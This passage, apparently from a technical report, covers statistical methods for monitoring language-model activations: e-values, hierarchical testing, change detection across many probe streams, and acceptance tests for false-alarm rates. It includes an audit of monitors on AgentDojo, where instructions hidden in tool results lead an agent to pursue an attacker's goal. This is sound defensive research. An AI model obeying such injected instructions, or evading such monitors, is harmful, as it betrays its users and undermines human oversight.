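A change in one readout can disappear in the average for the whole model. If one readout has an e-value of 400 and 95 others have 1, the mean is 5.2, well below the threshold of 20. The same readout passed when there were only 16 taps. A top-down search stops at the whole-model average and never reaches this readout, although the mean for its layer would be 134.

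The tree can therefore locate a change only if the test at the top detects it. In the earlier comparison of merging rules, Stouffer's rule detected a large shift in one of 96 readouts only 3% of the time. A tree with that rule at the top could locate the readout at most 3% of the time, however good the tests below it were. Bonferroni or Simes is safer at the top when a change may affect only one readout.

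The same trade-off appears in brain imaging. *More Specific Signal Detection in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* found that first testing regions improved specificity at the region level but missed weak signals in regions that failed that test. *Incorporating Phylogenetic Information* compared methods for finding bacteria linked to a condition and found that using the bacteria's evolutionary tree did not improve detection. A tree is most useful when changes tend to occur together in the same branch.

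Testing can instead start with individual hypotheses and work upwards, as in *A Bottom-up Approach to Testing Hypotheses* (2019). This removes the test at the top but doesn't guarantee more discoveries. A bottom-up version that Mandozzi and Bühlmann tried had substantially less power than their top-down method.

Operators can group the readouts by kind of probe instead of by layer. An attack that shifts the cyber probe at all 32 layers affects only four of the 12 readouts in each block of layers, but all 32 readouts in the cyber group. Benjamini and Bogomolov recommend forming families along the dimension that matters most for the conclusions. Putting the three kinds of probe at the top of the tree suits operators who want to know which concept is involved, while putting blocks there suits those who want to know where in the network to look. Running both trees under one family-wise limit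 requires dividing $\alpha$ between them.

Engineers must normally choose the tree before looking at the test data. Suppose a real change elsewhere has correctly set off the alarm for the whole model, and 16 other readouts are unchanged and independent. An engineer groups the four with the smallest p-values into one "block" and applies Fisher's rule at a 1.25% level. The test wrongly rejects this block more than a third of the time, because the engineer chose its members for their small p-values. Engineers can safely base the tree on the model's architecture or on correlations measured on separate normal traffic.

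Means of e-values are an exception, because they limit false alarms even if the engineer draws the groups after seeing the e-values. With thresholds of 20, 80 and 320, a group is rejected only if its e-values add up to at least 320. If a rejected group contains only unchanged taps, the total over all unchanged taps must be at least 320. The expected total is at most 16, so this happens with probability at most 5%.

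For other methods, splitting the data allows some freedom in how the tree is drawn. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) divided 1,200 text sequences into 60% for training a sparse autoencoder, 20% for selecting features and 20% for judging them. A monitor could similarly use earlier incidents to draw the tree and later ones to test it.

### A named tap may not be the cause

A disturbance at layer 6 usually passes into the later layers, so the readouts at layers 7 to 32 may all behave abnormally. Flagging any abnormal readout is statistically correct because its null hypothesis is false, but repairing or removing the flagged layer might not fix the problem at layer 6.

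The strongest evidence can also appear far from the source. Suppose a disturbance at layer 6 raises the probe score there by one standard deviation and the score at layer 20 by four, because later layers amplify it. With normally distributed scores and a Bonferroni level of 0.052%, the monitor flags layer 20 about 76% of the time and layer 6 about 1% of the time. Choosing the earliest flagged layer would usually miss the source too, because layer 6 is so rarely flagged.

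Sparse-autoencoder features have the same problem. The 146 features that Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found correlate with failure, but Holm's correction can't establish that any of them causes a wrong answer. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* found that features selected by comparing reasoning with other text can merely accompany reasoning. In a small experiment, steering the model with such features barely changed its results on the tested benchmarks.

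Establishing a cause requires changing the model's activations and observing the effect. With a procedure called patching, an engineer could rerun the flagged response, replace what layer 6 adds to the residual stream with what it adds on a matched normal response, and see whether the later readouts return to normal. If they do, and patching layer 20 in the same way doesn't return the readouts after it to normal, layer 6 is the more likely source.

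How a feature is removed affects what the experiment shows. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* first removed a feature by erasing its entire direction from the activations, which can also delete information from other features that share the direction. The revised experiment subtracted only the feature's own contribution and gave each feature three controls with similar average activation. These controls show whether any equally large disturbance would have had the same effect.

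Interventions need error control too. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real* (2025) points out that measuring causal effects doesn't solve the multiple-testing problem when researchers try thousands of features. If an engineer patches all 32 layers and tests each at 5%, one or two will appear to matter by chance. One solution is to apply e-BH to removal experiments, as Khera did. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary* (2026) used BH to judge the effects of removing features that respond to a single word or word piece.

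*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) develops confidence intervals for patching effects that remain valid when researchers watch the results and stop early. In experiments that included circuits in GPT-2 small, intervals based on betting reduced the work needed to certify a claim by a factor of 10 to 30. The conclusions depended on which interventions the experiment sampled, so a layer that matters under one set of replacement activations may not matter under another.

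Sometimes no layer is the source, as when a pasted log file sets off a probe in a network that is working normally.

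## Running the monitor continuously and naming the streams that changed

An e-process reacts slowly to a change that follows a long normal period, because Skeptic has little money left by then. *Change detection* methods avoid this delay by continually opening new bets. Engineers first developed them for quality control in factories, usually for one stream. With 96 streams running for months, false alarms are certain eventually, so a guarantee about which streams the monitor names must account for time.

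### A new bet at every response

Suppose that a new Skeptic arrives at every response with one dollar, and that all the Skeptics place the same bets from then on. If $L_t$ is the payoff per dollar at response $t$, their total wealth is

$$M_t = (M_{t-1} + 1)\,L_t, \qquad M_0 = 0$$

This is the *Shiryaev–Roberts* (SR) statistic. The *CUSUM* statistic, short for cumulative sum, follows only the richest Skeptic:

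$$M_t = \max(M_{t-1}, 1)\,L_t$$

The Skeptic who arrives just as a change begins has a full dollar, so losses from the normal period don't matter. In the invented run below, each dollar bet returns $8 when a response exceeds the probe's threshold and $0.63 when it doesn't.

| Response | One Skeptic from the start | SR | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| after 20 below the threshold | 0.0001 | 1.7 | 0.63 |
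| above | 0.0008 | 21.7 | 8 |
| below | 0.0005 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| above | 0.004 | 123 | 40 |
| above | 0.03 | 990 | 323 |

The new dollars weaken the guarantee. If every bet is fair, the Skeptics' total after $t$ normal responses averages at most $t$ dollars, because one dollar arrives at each response and betting doesn't add to it on average. The same holds if someone stops at a time $\tau$ that depends on the data:

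$$E[M_\tau] \le E[\tau]$$

A nonnegative process that starts at zero and has this property is an *e-detector*. CUSUM is never larger than SR, so it is an e-detector too. If the monitor raises an alarm when $M_t$ reaches $b$, the wealth at that moment is at least $b$, so the expected time to a false alarm is also at least $b$. A threshold of 100 therefore guarantees an average run length (ARL) of at least 100 responses. For the single Skeptic, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm at the same threshold to 1%.

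Ettifouri's monitor for reasoning models reset Skeptic's wealth to one dollar whenever it fell below that, so it is a CUSUM. Even with fair bets, its threshold of 20 would have guaranteed only an average of 20 tokens before a false alarm.

The choice between SR and CUSUM matters little in practice. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, compared them at an ARL of 1,000. Both were slowest when the change came at the start, because the statistics had to climb from their initial values. CUSUM had the shorter delay in that worst case, but SR was faster for many later changes.

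### How fast one stream can react

After a change, the logarithm of a well-chosen bet's wealth grows by a steady average amount $I$ at each observation. This is the *information per observation*, or Kullback–Leibler divergence. For normally distributed scores whose mean shifts by $\mu$ standard deviations, $I = \mu^2/2$. Reaching a threshold $b$ therefore takes about

$$\frac{\ln b}{I}$$

observations. Halme and Koivunen give a matching lower limit, $\ln(\text{ARL})/I$, on the worst-case average delay of any detector when the ARL is large. For a shift of half a standard deviation, $I$ is 0.125, so an ARL of 1,000 costs about 55 observations and an ARL of one million about 111. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the delay.

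Itkin (2026) applied this theory to language models in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*. The change to detect was the first token of a hallucination, a passage in which the model makes something up. The test set had 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people have marked the hallucinated passages. Of these answers, 943 contained at least one hallucination. Each token came with 33 measurements, all taken from outside the network. They included the token's log-probability and signals from a model that checks whether one statement follows from another.

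Itkin set every detector to an ARL of 100 tokens:

| Detector | Average delay for onsets caught | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on single tokens | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees on single tokens | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

A recurrent network reads tokens in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones, so its output can replace the accumulated evidence in a CUSUM, and Itkin calls it a learned CUSUM. It reacted almost three times as fast as logistic regression, but the fastest version also detected the fewest onsets. Counting each missed onset as a delay lasting to the end of the answer raises the average delay to between 56 and 66 tokens.

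Most of the gain came from scoring single tokens better. Replacing logistic regression with decision trees accounted for 12.9 of the 19 tokens saved, and accumulating the trees' scores accounted for 4.5. The further gain from the recurrent network was within the noise. The theoretical minimum was 1.3 tokens, based on an estimated 3.5 units of information in the measurements at each token, but the learned score captured only 0.78 units. Engineers who want faster alarms may therefore gain more from improving the readout than from changing how its scores are added up.

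An ARL of 100 tokens is also very short for answers of about 120 tokens. If false alarms occurred independently, about 70% of clean answers would trigger at least one. Itkin calculates that limiting false alarms to 1% of answers would require a rate of about one per 10,000 tokens. By the formula above, that change would roughly double the minimum delay, and it would probably lower the share of onsets caught.

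### Why a long run length doesn't protect the list of names

Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that a monitor that names streams can't have a finite ARL and also usefully limit the false discovery rate (FDR) or the family-wise error rate at every possible stopping time. If no stream ever changes and the expected time to the first alarm is finite, an alarm is still certain to come eventually. Someone who stops at that alarm has a list on which every name is false, so the false share is 100%, and so is the chance of at least one false name. Raising the ARL from 1,000 to one million delays this list but doesn't make it more accurate.

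A method can still have a low FDR at any time chosen in advance. Axel Gandy and F. D.-H. Lau designed one that applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to CUSUM statistics at every time step. In Dandapanthula and Ramdas's simulations where no stream changed and the limit was 5%, its FDR was 5.1% at time 100, 5.4% at time 200 and 4.7% at time 400. When the analyst stopped at the first alarm, the FDR was 90.6%. Operators usually look at a monitor because it has just raised an alarm, so 90.6% is the relevant figure for them.

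### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas resolve the conflict by letting the permitted error grow with time. They define *error over patience* as

$$\sup \frac{\text{error at time } \tau}{E[\tau]}$$

where the supremum, the largest value approached, covers every combination of change times and every stopping rule with a finite expected duration. The error can be the FDR, the family-wise error rate or the expected number of false names. If error over patience is at most $\alpha$, any rule that runs for an expected $B$ responses has an error of at most $\alpha B$. An operator who wants an FDR of at most 5% over an expected 400 responses can therefore set $\alpha = 0.05/400$, or 1 in 8,000.

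The procedure, called e-d-BH, maintains one e-detector for each of the $K$ streams and applies e-BH to their current values. To name $r$ streams together, it requires each of them to have a value of at least

$$\frac{K}{\alpha r}$$

The stricter e-d-Bonferroni procedure names a stream only when that stream's value reaches $K/\alpha$. It limits the expected number of wrongly named streams instead of their expected share among all named streams.

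The proof is the same as for e-BH, except that the value of an unchanged stream averages at most $E[\tau]$ instead of one, so the limit on the FDR becomes $\alpha E[\tau]$. The streams may depend on one another in any way, as long as each e-detector is valid given the joint history. A stream stops contributing to the limit once it has changed, because naming it is then correct.

With 100 streams and $\alpha$ at 1 in 8,000, the threshold for naming $r$ streams together is $800{,}000/r$. One stream alone needs a value of 800,000, ten need 80,000 each and fifty need 16,000 each. If nothing changes, the expected time to the first alarm is at least 8,000 responses. If an operator acts only when five streams are named together, and at most two have really changed, at least three of the five names are false, a share of 60%. The expected wait for such a list is therefore at least 0.6 × 8,000 = 4,800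 responses. With e-d-Bonferroni, it would be at least 3 × 8,000 = 24,000.

The guarantee applies only to the streams named at the moment the operator stops, not to every stream named up to then. A dashboard that keeps every stream named over the past month could contain a much larger share of false alarms.

### One hundred simulated streams

Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested these thresholds on 100 independent streams of normally distributed scores over 400 time steps. In the main setting, 50 streams shifted by half a standard deviation at time 101. Each method stopped at its first report, and they ran the simulation 3,000 times.

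| Method | FDR with no changes | FDR with 50 changes | Changed streams in the first report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 2.7% | 0.3% | 2.1 | 29 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 2.7% | 0.3% | 1.1 | 30 |
| Gandy–Lau at 5% | 90.6% | 62.0% | 1.2 | 12 |
| Gandy–Lau at 5%/400 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.8 | 38 |

The delays exclude runs in which a method reported before the change. Gandy–Lau at the ordinary 5% level looks fastest partly because it reported too early in 61% of runs. Dividing its level by 400 solves the early reporting but makes it about nine observations slower than e-d-BH.

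The first report names only about two of the 50 changed streams, so an engineer who wants to know how far a disturbance has spread must keep the monitor running. In a second experiment, Dandapanthula and Ramdas measured how long each method took to name 80% of the changed streams at the same time. They also ran a separate SR detector on each stream with a threshold of 8,000, which is not adjusted for the number of streams.

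| Method | False alarm within 400 steps, no changes | Delay with 10 changed | Delay with 50 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 3.1% | 85 | 77 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 3.1% | 104 | 112 |
| Separate detectors | 97.0% | 61 | 68 |

All the detectors in these experiments were given the exact size of the shift. They would be slower on activations, where nobody knows beforehand how an attack will move a probe's scores.

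A method that makes correct assumptions about when changes occur can report them sooner. One Bayesian method in the comparison assumed that each stream had a 50% chance of changing and that changes came after 100 steps on average. When the simulated data followed this pattern, the method reported after 26 observations with an FDR of 3.8%, while e-d-BH took 53. When all the changes came at time 251 instead, most of its first reports came too early and its FDR rose to 92%. Attackers choose their own timing, so such an assumption is risky for a misuse monitor.

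### What each extra tap costs

Monitoring $K$ streams instead of one multiplies the Bonferroni threshold by $K$, and the extra evidence takes about

$$\frac{\ln K}{I}$$

observations to collect. For 100 streams and a shift of half a standard deviation, this is 4.6/0.125, or about 37. The simulations came close to this figure, with e-d-Bonferroni 42 observations slower than separate detectors when 10 streams changed and 44 slower when 50 did.

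The added delay grows slowly with the number of taps. Going from 100 to 1,000 taps adds 18 observations, and each doubling adds five to six. This added delay shrinks quickly as changes get larger. With 100 taps and a shift of one standard deviation, it is about nine observations. Adding a tap is therefore worthwhile if it responds clearly to changes that the others miss, but a nearly useless tap delays detection at all the others.

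e-d-BH recovers part of the cost when many streams change together, because its threshold depends on $K/r$ instead of $K$. To name 8 of 10 changed streams, the formula predicts an extra delay of $\ln(100/8)/0.125$, or 20 observations, and the simulation gave 23. For 40 of 50, the figures are 7 and 9.

Other streams can lower the threshold, but they can't supply evidence about whether a particular stream has changed. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that, for independent streams and very strict error limits, no method can name changed streams much faster than $\ln(1/\alpha)/I$. Dubey and Huo (2026) draw the same distinction between a group and its members in *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses*. If $l$ independent streams have changed, evidence that something in the group has changed can grow $l$ times as fast as the evidence from one stream, but evidence about each individual stream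 grows no faster.

A general alarm is worth running alongside the naming procedure because it can detect a change sooner. Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested both on 50 streams with shifts of 0.4 standard deviations, with all methods set to an ARL of about 1,000. When 25 streams changed, a detector that adds up the logarithmic CUSUM statistics of all streams raised an alarm after 8 observations, while the naming procedure, e-d-BH, took 27. When only five changed, the delays were 37 and 44 observations. Taps in one transformer would gain less from pooling, since neighbouring layers largely repeat the same information.

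### Three guarantees and their cost for late changes

Error over patience is one of three guarantees that an operator can choose. It uses a constant threshold, so a change after a year is as easy to detect as one on the first day, but the limit on the error rises with the number of responses the monitor is expected to run for. With $\alpha$ at 1 in 8,000, the FDR limit is 5% for an expected 400 responses and 50% for 4,000. At 8,000 it reaches 100%, so it no longer restricts the share of streams named wrongly.

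An operator who inspects the monitor only at times fixed in advance, such as every Monday morning, can limit the FDR at each of those times. Lee, Chen and Li (2025), in *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks*, divide each SR statistic by the elapsed time $t$. An unchanged stream's SR statistic averages at most $t$ at that time, so the result is an e-value that e-BH can use directly. The threshold for the undivided SR statistic becomes $Kt/(\alpha r)$, where $\alpha$ is now the FDR limit at each time.

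In the 100-stream experiment, this method named 80% of the changed streams eight or nine observations sooner than e-d-BH, because its threshold was lower until time 400. The guarantee doesn't hold if monitoring stops at the first alarm. When no streams changed, Dandapanthula and Ramdas measured an FDR of 0.15% at time 400 and 5.9% at the first alarm within the 400 steps.

The strongest guarantee limits the FDR at every stopping time, however long the monitor runs, and it requires an e-process for each stream. Skeptic divides a single dollar among all possible starting times instead of receiving a new dollar at every response. For example, Skeptic can reserve $1/(j(j+1))$ dollars for bets that begin at response $j$. The first response then gets 50 cents, the second about 17, and the 101st about a hundredth of a cent. These amounts add up to one dollar, so the average wealth on normal traffic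 never exceeds one dollar. If no stream changes, the probability of ever naming one is at most $\alpha$. A monitor with this guarantee must therefore have an infinite ARL, so it avoids the conflict between a finite ARL and FDR control.

Late changes are harder to detect because the bets on them start with so little money. The next table shows roughly how many observations a monitor with 100 streams needs to name one changed stream after a shift of half a standard deviation. Each estimate is the logarithm of the required growth divided by 0.125, and leaves out any contribution from bets that started at other times.

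| Change begins at response | Error over patience, 5% per 400 responses | 5% at each fixed time | 5% at every stopping time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 109 | 103 | 135 |
| 10,001 | 109 | 135 | 208 |
| 1,000,001 | 109 | 171 | 282 |

The constant 109 in the first column comes with a tradeoff. To guarantee 5% over a million responses using error over patience, an operator would need a threshold of two billion, and the delay would be about 171 observations.

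When an agent's task has a known maximum length, error over patience is the natural choice, because setting $\alpha$ to 5% divided by that length keeps the ordinary FDR at or below 5% wherever the task stops. A known maximum also allows lower thresholds. Dubey and Huo simulated a medical trial with ten groups of at most 31 patients and found that a threshold valid for unlimited monitoring produced only a third to two fifths of the permitted error. Calculating the thresholds for the actual length lowered them by 40 to 52%. Halving a threshold allows a shift of half a standard deviation to be detected between five and six observations sooner.

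### When other streams give away the next score

All three guarantees assume that each stream's bets are fair given the joint history, not just the stream's own past. Hartog and Lei call an e-process *global* if it is valid on the joint history and *local* if it is valid on its own stream's past.

In an example from Dandapanthula and Ramdas, the second stream always shows the next value of the first. Suppose the first stream is fair coin flips, and a bet on each one either doubles Skeptic's money or loses it all. The game is fair for anyone who sees only the first stream, but someone who also sees the second can stop just before a loss. With a limit of ten flips, this strategy turns one dollar into six dollars on average.

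Transformer readouts could leak information in a weaker form. The residual stream at one token helps determine later tokens, so a probe at layer 20 may help predict the score of a cyber probe at layer 10 a few tokens later. Bets based only on the cyber probe's own past would then be unfair to Forecaster given the joint history of the probes.

The simplest remedy is to use a longer time unit, such as a whole conversation. If successive conversations come from unrelated users and are independent, earlier conversations don't help predict the next one's scores. A bet that is fair for one conversation is then also fair given the joint history of all 96 readouts, however strongly they depend on one another within a conversation. This remedy doesn't work inside a single conversation or agent task, where each response depends on the previous one.

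A second remedy is to use bets that require very little information about the joint history. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated one that pays 1.5 dollars if a score is above zero and 0.5 if it is below. This bet is fair whenever both outcomes are equally likely given everything that has happened so far, and a single extreme score can't produce a huge payoff. They tested it on 100 streams with frequent extreme values and a correlation of 0.5, and shifted 20 of the streams. The FDR stayed well below 5%, and the procedures eventually named nearly all the changed streams.

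To use this bet on activations, an engineer would have to predict the median of each readout's next score from all earlier scores and bet on whether the actual score is higher. If poor predictions left 55% of normal scores above the predicted median, the bet would return 1.05 dollars on average, so it would no longer be fair.

Bonferroni thresholds need no remedy if each stream's bets are fair given its own past. Whether a stream's wealth ever reaches 2,000 dollars depends only on that stream, so by Ville's inequality the chance is at most 1 in 2,000, even if the other streams are also being watched. With 100 streams, the chance of naming any unchanged stream is therefore at most 5%. The same argument covers e-d-Bonferroni over 400 responses, because an unchanged stream's e-detector reaches 800,000 within those responses with probability at most 400/800,000, or 1 in 2,000.

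Averages across streams and e-BH do need a correction. An *adjuster* provides it by reducing a stream's highest wealth so far, $P$, to an amount that is safe to report at any time. One choice is $\sqrt{P}/2$. By Ville's inequality, $1/P$ is a valid p-value even for an endless run, and the calibrator $1/(2\sqrt{p})$ turns it into $\sqrt{P}/2$, which averages at most one. Since the peak never falls, the adjusted value at any moment is no larger than its final value, so its average stays at most one even if someone chooses the moment by looking at the other streams.

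This protection delays detection. With 100 streams and a 5% limit, e-BH needs a value of 2,000 to name one stream. Without an adjuster, a one-dollar bet that begins at the change reaches this value in about 61 observations when the shift is half a standard deviation. With $\sqrt{P}/2$, the peak must reach 16 million, which takes about 133 observations. The gentler adjuster $0.1 \times P^{0.9}$ needs a peak of about 60,000, which takes 88. Even with the gentler adjuster, e-BH has a lower threshold than unadjusted Bonferroni only when it names at least 22 streams together. Bonferroni is therefore usually the better choice for engineers who are unsure about the joint history, unless they expect a change to affect a large share of the streams.

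### Adding and removing taps

Engineers will want to add a probe for a newly discovered attack or remove one that has become unreliable. Lee and colleagues allow this in a network of sensors, provided the number active at once never exceeds a fixed limit $K$. The decision to add or remove a sensor may depend on everything observed so far, including earlier detections, but not on future observations. The operator can switch off a sensor after naming it as changed or keep it running.

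The thresholds depend on the maximum number of readouts instead of the current number, so reserving spare places slightly increases the detection delay. Reserving 128 places for a monitor that now has 96 readouts adds about two observations to the delay for a shift of half a standard deviation.

A tap that joins late and behaves abnormally from the start will still stand out quickly. Lee and colleagues average the evidence over all possible starting times and skip any period when the sensor was inactive. If a tap joins at response 501, the first 501 starting times all count the evidence from its first score onward. At response 600, that evidence has a weight of 501/600 in the average.

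The guarantee fails if an engineer picks a probe because its scores in old logs look strange and then counts those same scores as evidence of a change. The evidence should start with the first response after the decision to add the probe. The guarantee also fails if the new probe doesn't get its own calibration, since Lee and colleagues assume that the distribution of its normal scores is known from the start.

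In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) monitored a changing set of streams in real data. They described 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT with sparse-autoencoder features, such as whether a post mentions emotional attachment to the chatbot. They computed these features from numerical representations of the posts, not from ChatGPT's activations. For each feature of interest, a sequential test raises an alert when the feature's average on new posts rises above a chosen multiple of its earlier average. The analyst may add, replace or remove features in response to the data, and the error levels of the features being tracked add up to the total $\alpha$.

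The method detected growing emotional engagement in the historical posts by October 2024. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May of that year, and the model's behaviour was not widely discussed in public until April 2025. This single retrospective case shows that the method can find a slow trend, but not how often it would raise false alerts on other forums.

Removing a feature doesn't undo what it has already added to the chance of a false alert. Suppose an operator tracks ten features at a level of 0.5% each and replaces all of them every month. The chance of a false alert about any one set is at most 5%, but the upper bound for the year is 60%. To keep that bound at 5%, the levels of all 120 features must add up to 5%.

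Dai and colleagues also test whether the autoencoder still describes new posts accurately and retrain it when its error rises too far. After retraining, some features may have split, merged or disappeared, so the analyst has to review the tracked features. A monitor with sparse-autoencoder taps would face the same problem after an update to the language model, because the old features might no longer describe the model's activations well.

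### One alarm after another

A monitor that has raised an alarm usually has to start again. Dandapanthula and Ramdas assume that each stream changes at most once, and they leave repeated changes to future work. One way to handle a long series of alarms is to treat each task or model version as a new hypothesis and control the FDR over the growing list of discoveries.

Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, study this problem for hypotheses that arrive one at a time without a known end. The LOND rule, an earlier method that they build on, tests hypothesis number $t$ at level

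$$\alpha_t = \alpha\,\gamma_t\,(D_{t-1} + 1)$$

where $D_{t-1}$ is the number of earlier discoveries and the discounts $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$ are fixed in advance and add up to at most one. As in the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, each discovery loosens the tests of other hypotheses, but here only the later ones.

Suppose the limit is 5% and the discounts are $1/(t(t+1))$. If the first nine agent tasks produced no discoveries, the tenth has a level of 0.045%, so an e-value must reach 2,200. If three of the nine produced discoveries, the level is 0.18% and an e-value must reach 550.

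LOND controls the FDR when the p-values are independent or positively dependent. Agent tasks can depend on one another in other ways, such as by sharing files, and p-values then need a further correction. The usual correction divides the level for the tenth task by 2.93, and the divisor keeps growing with the number of tasks. e-LOND, Xu and Ramdas's version for e-values, controls the FDR under any dependence without this correction. Each task's e-value can come from an e-process stopped at any time, so the operator can halt a suspicious task early and still include it in the list.

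Online rules become very strict when discoveries are rare. If the discounts never increase, $\gamma_t$ can be at most $1/t$. After a million tasks with 99 discoveries, the level is at most 5% × 100/1,000,000, or 0.0005%, so another discovery requires an e-value of at least 200,000. A short conversation is unlikely to provide that much evidence. The rules are more practical for a shorter list of hypotheses with more data for each, such as whether each new version of a model changed how the existing readouts behave.

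## Checking that the assembled monitor keeps its false-alarm rate

Every guarantee on a monitor's false-alarm rate depends on assumptions, such as independent calibration units or bets that are fair given the joint history, and these can fail without any visible sign. Engineers can check the false-alarm rate directly by running the finished monitor on normal traffic that was not used to build it and counting the alarms. The rate may still rise after deployment, because normal traffic changes.

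### An acceptance test in five steps

1. Freeze everything that can affect an alarm.
2. Replay normal traffic that nobody used to build the monitor.
3. Count alarms per alarm unit.
4. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the false-alarm rate.
5. Measure detection and delay with the same thresholds.

Freezing the monitor means fixing the taps, the probes' weights, the merging rule, the tree, the thresholds and the rule for restarting after an alarm. Gao, who audited several activation monitors in October 2026, stored digital fingerprints of the thresholds before opening the test data and used the data only once. The code for one benchmark raised an alarm when a score equalled the threshold, but the guarantee requires alarms only for scores above it. Gao fixed this after the test and confirmed that every test decision stayed the same. If any decision had changed, the corrected monitor would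 have needed new test data.

The replay should run all taps together and keep responses in their original order, because shuffling them would change how alarms cluster. The test traffic must not share users, tasks or templates with the data used to build the monitor. In a dataset Gao used to predict refusals, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data. Dropping them changed the detection rate only from 72% to 71%, but nobody could have known beforehand that the effect would be so small. Reviewers should also read every response that sets off an alarm, since recorded traffic may contain a few real attacks.

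The confidence limit depends on how many independent units are in the replay and how many of them raise an alarm. The table gives the smallest replay needed to show with 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is no higher than a given limit.

| Units with a false alarm | Units needed for a 5% limit | Units needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
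| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |

Many good monitors fail the smallest test, which requires 299 units without an alarm. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5% passes it only 22% of the time. With 1,049 units and up to five alarms allowed, the same monitor passes 57% of the time, and raising that to about 90% takes roughly 2,600 units. Engineers have to set the number of units beforehand, because extending the replay until the monitor passes would be another case of repeatedly checking accumulating data.

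A monitor that fails needs fresh test data after each repair. Even then, if engineers try five versions that all have false-alarm rates just above the limit, there is a 23% chance that at least one passes.

If the target is an average run length, the replay has to be long. If false alarms occur independently at a constant rate, showing with 95% confidence that the average run length is at least 10,000 responses requires about 30,000 normal responses without an alarm.

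Normal traffic can't fully test whether the monitor flags the right readouts, because every flag is false when nothing has changed. Engineers could add a constant to the recorded scores of four readouts, for example, and count how often the monitor flags any of the other 92. This would test the tree and its thresholds, and measure the delay between the change and the alarm. But the change wouldn't spread through later layers as a real disturbance does.

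### An audit of monitors for agents

Gao's main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the information an agent retrieves with its tools. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On the first model call after the agent received the hidden instructions, the monitor read the residual stream at one layer and predicted whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal.

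Gao counted alarms by security case, which is one task with one attack. The agent attempted each case ten times with different random choices. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor fired on any safe attempt, and as a detection if it fired on any attempt in which the agent obeyed the attacker. Of the 82 test cases, 75 had safe attempts and were used to measure false alarms, while 38 had attempts in which the agent obeyed and were used to measure detection. These totals include 31 cases that had both kinds of attempt and counted in both groups.

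Gao set the thresholds using 100 other cases, choosing the second-highest score for a 5% limit and the fifth-highest for a 10% limit. Gao compared the monitor with a text-based one that used the agent's visible history and forecasts from a larger language model.

| Monitor | False alarms, 5% setting | Detections, 5% setting | False alarms, 10% setting | Detections, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
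| Text only | 2 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Activation at the last token | 0 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 14 of 75 | 20 of 38 |
| Text and last-token activation | 0 of 75 | 1 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Activation averaged over the request | 0 of 75 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 |

The averaged-activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected nothing at the 5% false-alarm limit. AUROC covers every threshold, while performance at a 5% limit depends on the few safe cases with the highest scores. If those scores are higher than nearly all the unsafe ones, any threshold that meets the limit is too high to catch anything. Counting by case makes this worse, because each case has up to ten chances to produce a high safe score. The AUROC was calculated on single attempts, so it isn't directly comparable with detection per case. With only 38 cases, the result is compatible with a true detection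 rate of up to about 9%.

At the 10% setting, three of the four monitors detected more than half of the attacks but raised false alarms on 18.7% to 20.0% of cases. This is unlikely to be bad luck, because the activation monitor would have had only a 0.17% chance of raising 14 or more false alarms if the test cases came from the same population as the calibration cases. The text-only monitor had the same problem, so the cause was probably a difference between the calibration and test cases rather than the use of activations.

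At the 10% setting, the combined text-and-activation monitor had a false-alarm rate of 20.0% with ten attempts per case, and 11.8% with one attempt and a newly calibrated threshold. Gao repeated the one-attempt analysis for each of the ten random seeds. The detection rate ranged from 0% to 96%, so the result of a single-seed test would have depended heavily on the seed.

The false alarms were also unevenly spread across tasks. At the 5% setting, both of the text-only monitor's false alarms came from tasks that use the messaging service Slack. Its false-alarm rate was 14.3% on those tasks but 2.7% overall.

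The activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.87 on ST-WebAgentBench, but Gao had too few normal units to set a threshold. Each unit was a web-task template, so more runs of the same 23 templates would not have helped.

Results were better on two simpler problems, recognising high-stakes conversations and predicting refusals. At the 5% setting, monitors that combined text and activations detected 64% of the high-stakes conversations and 72% of the refusals, which was 26 and 11 percentage points more than text-only monitors did. Their false-alarm rates were 0.7% and 2.4%. Both detection rates were still below the 80% that Gao had required beforehand, though Gao does not present that figure as a universal standard.

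In an exploratory test on the refusal data, Gao trained a probe to do well specifically at low false-alarm rates. At the 10% setting, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A similar attempt for the 5% setting failed, reducing detection from 72% to 57%.

Gao's audit gives strong evidence that a high AUROC is not enough to approve an alarm, but it can't show how often monitors would fail in practice, and Gao does not claim that activation monitors fail in general. The AgentDojo test covered one model, one kind of attack and four groups of tasks, and it had fewer than the 40 unsafe cases that Gao had set as a minimum. The web test covered a single application. The analyses of the high-stakes and refusal data were not fresh tests, because Gao had already seen earlier results on those data. The ten-attempt unit also doesn't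 represent an agent that runs once or stops at its first alarm.

### Detecting a failure before it begins

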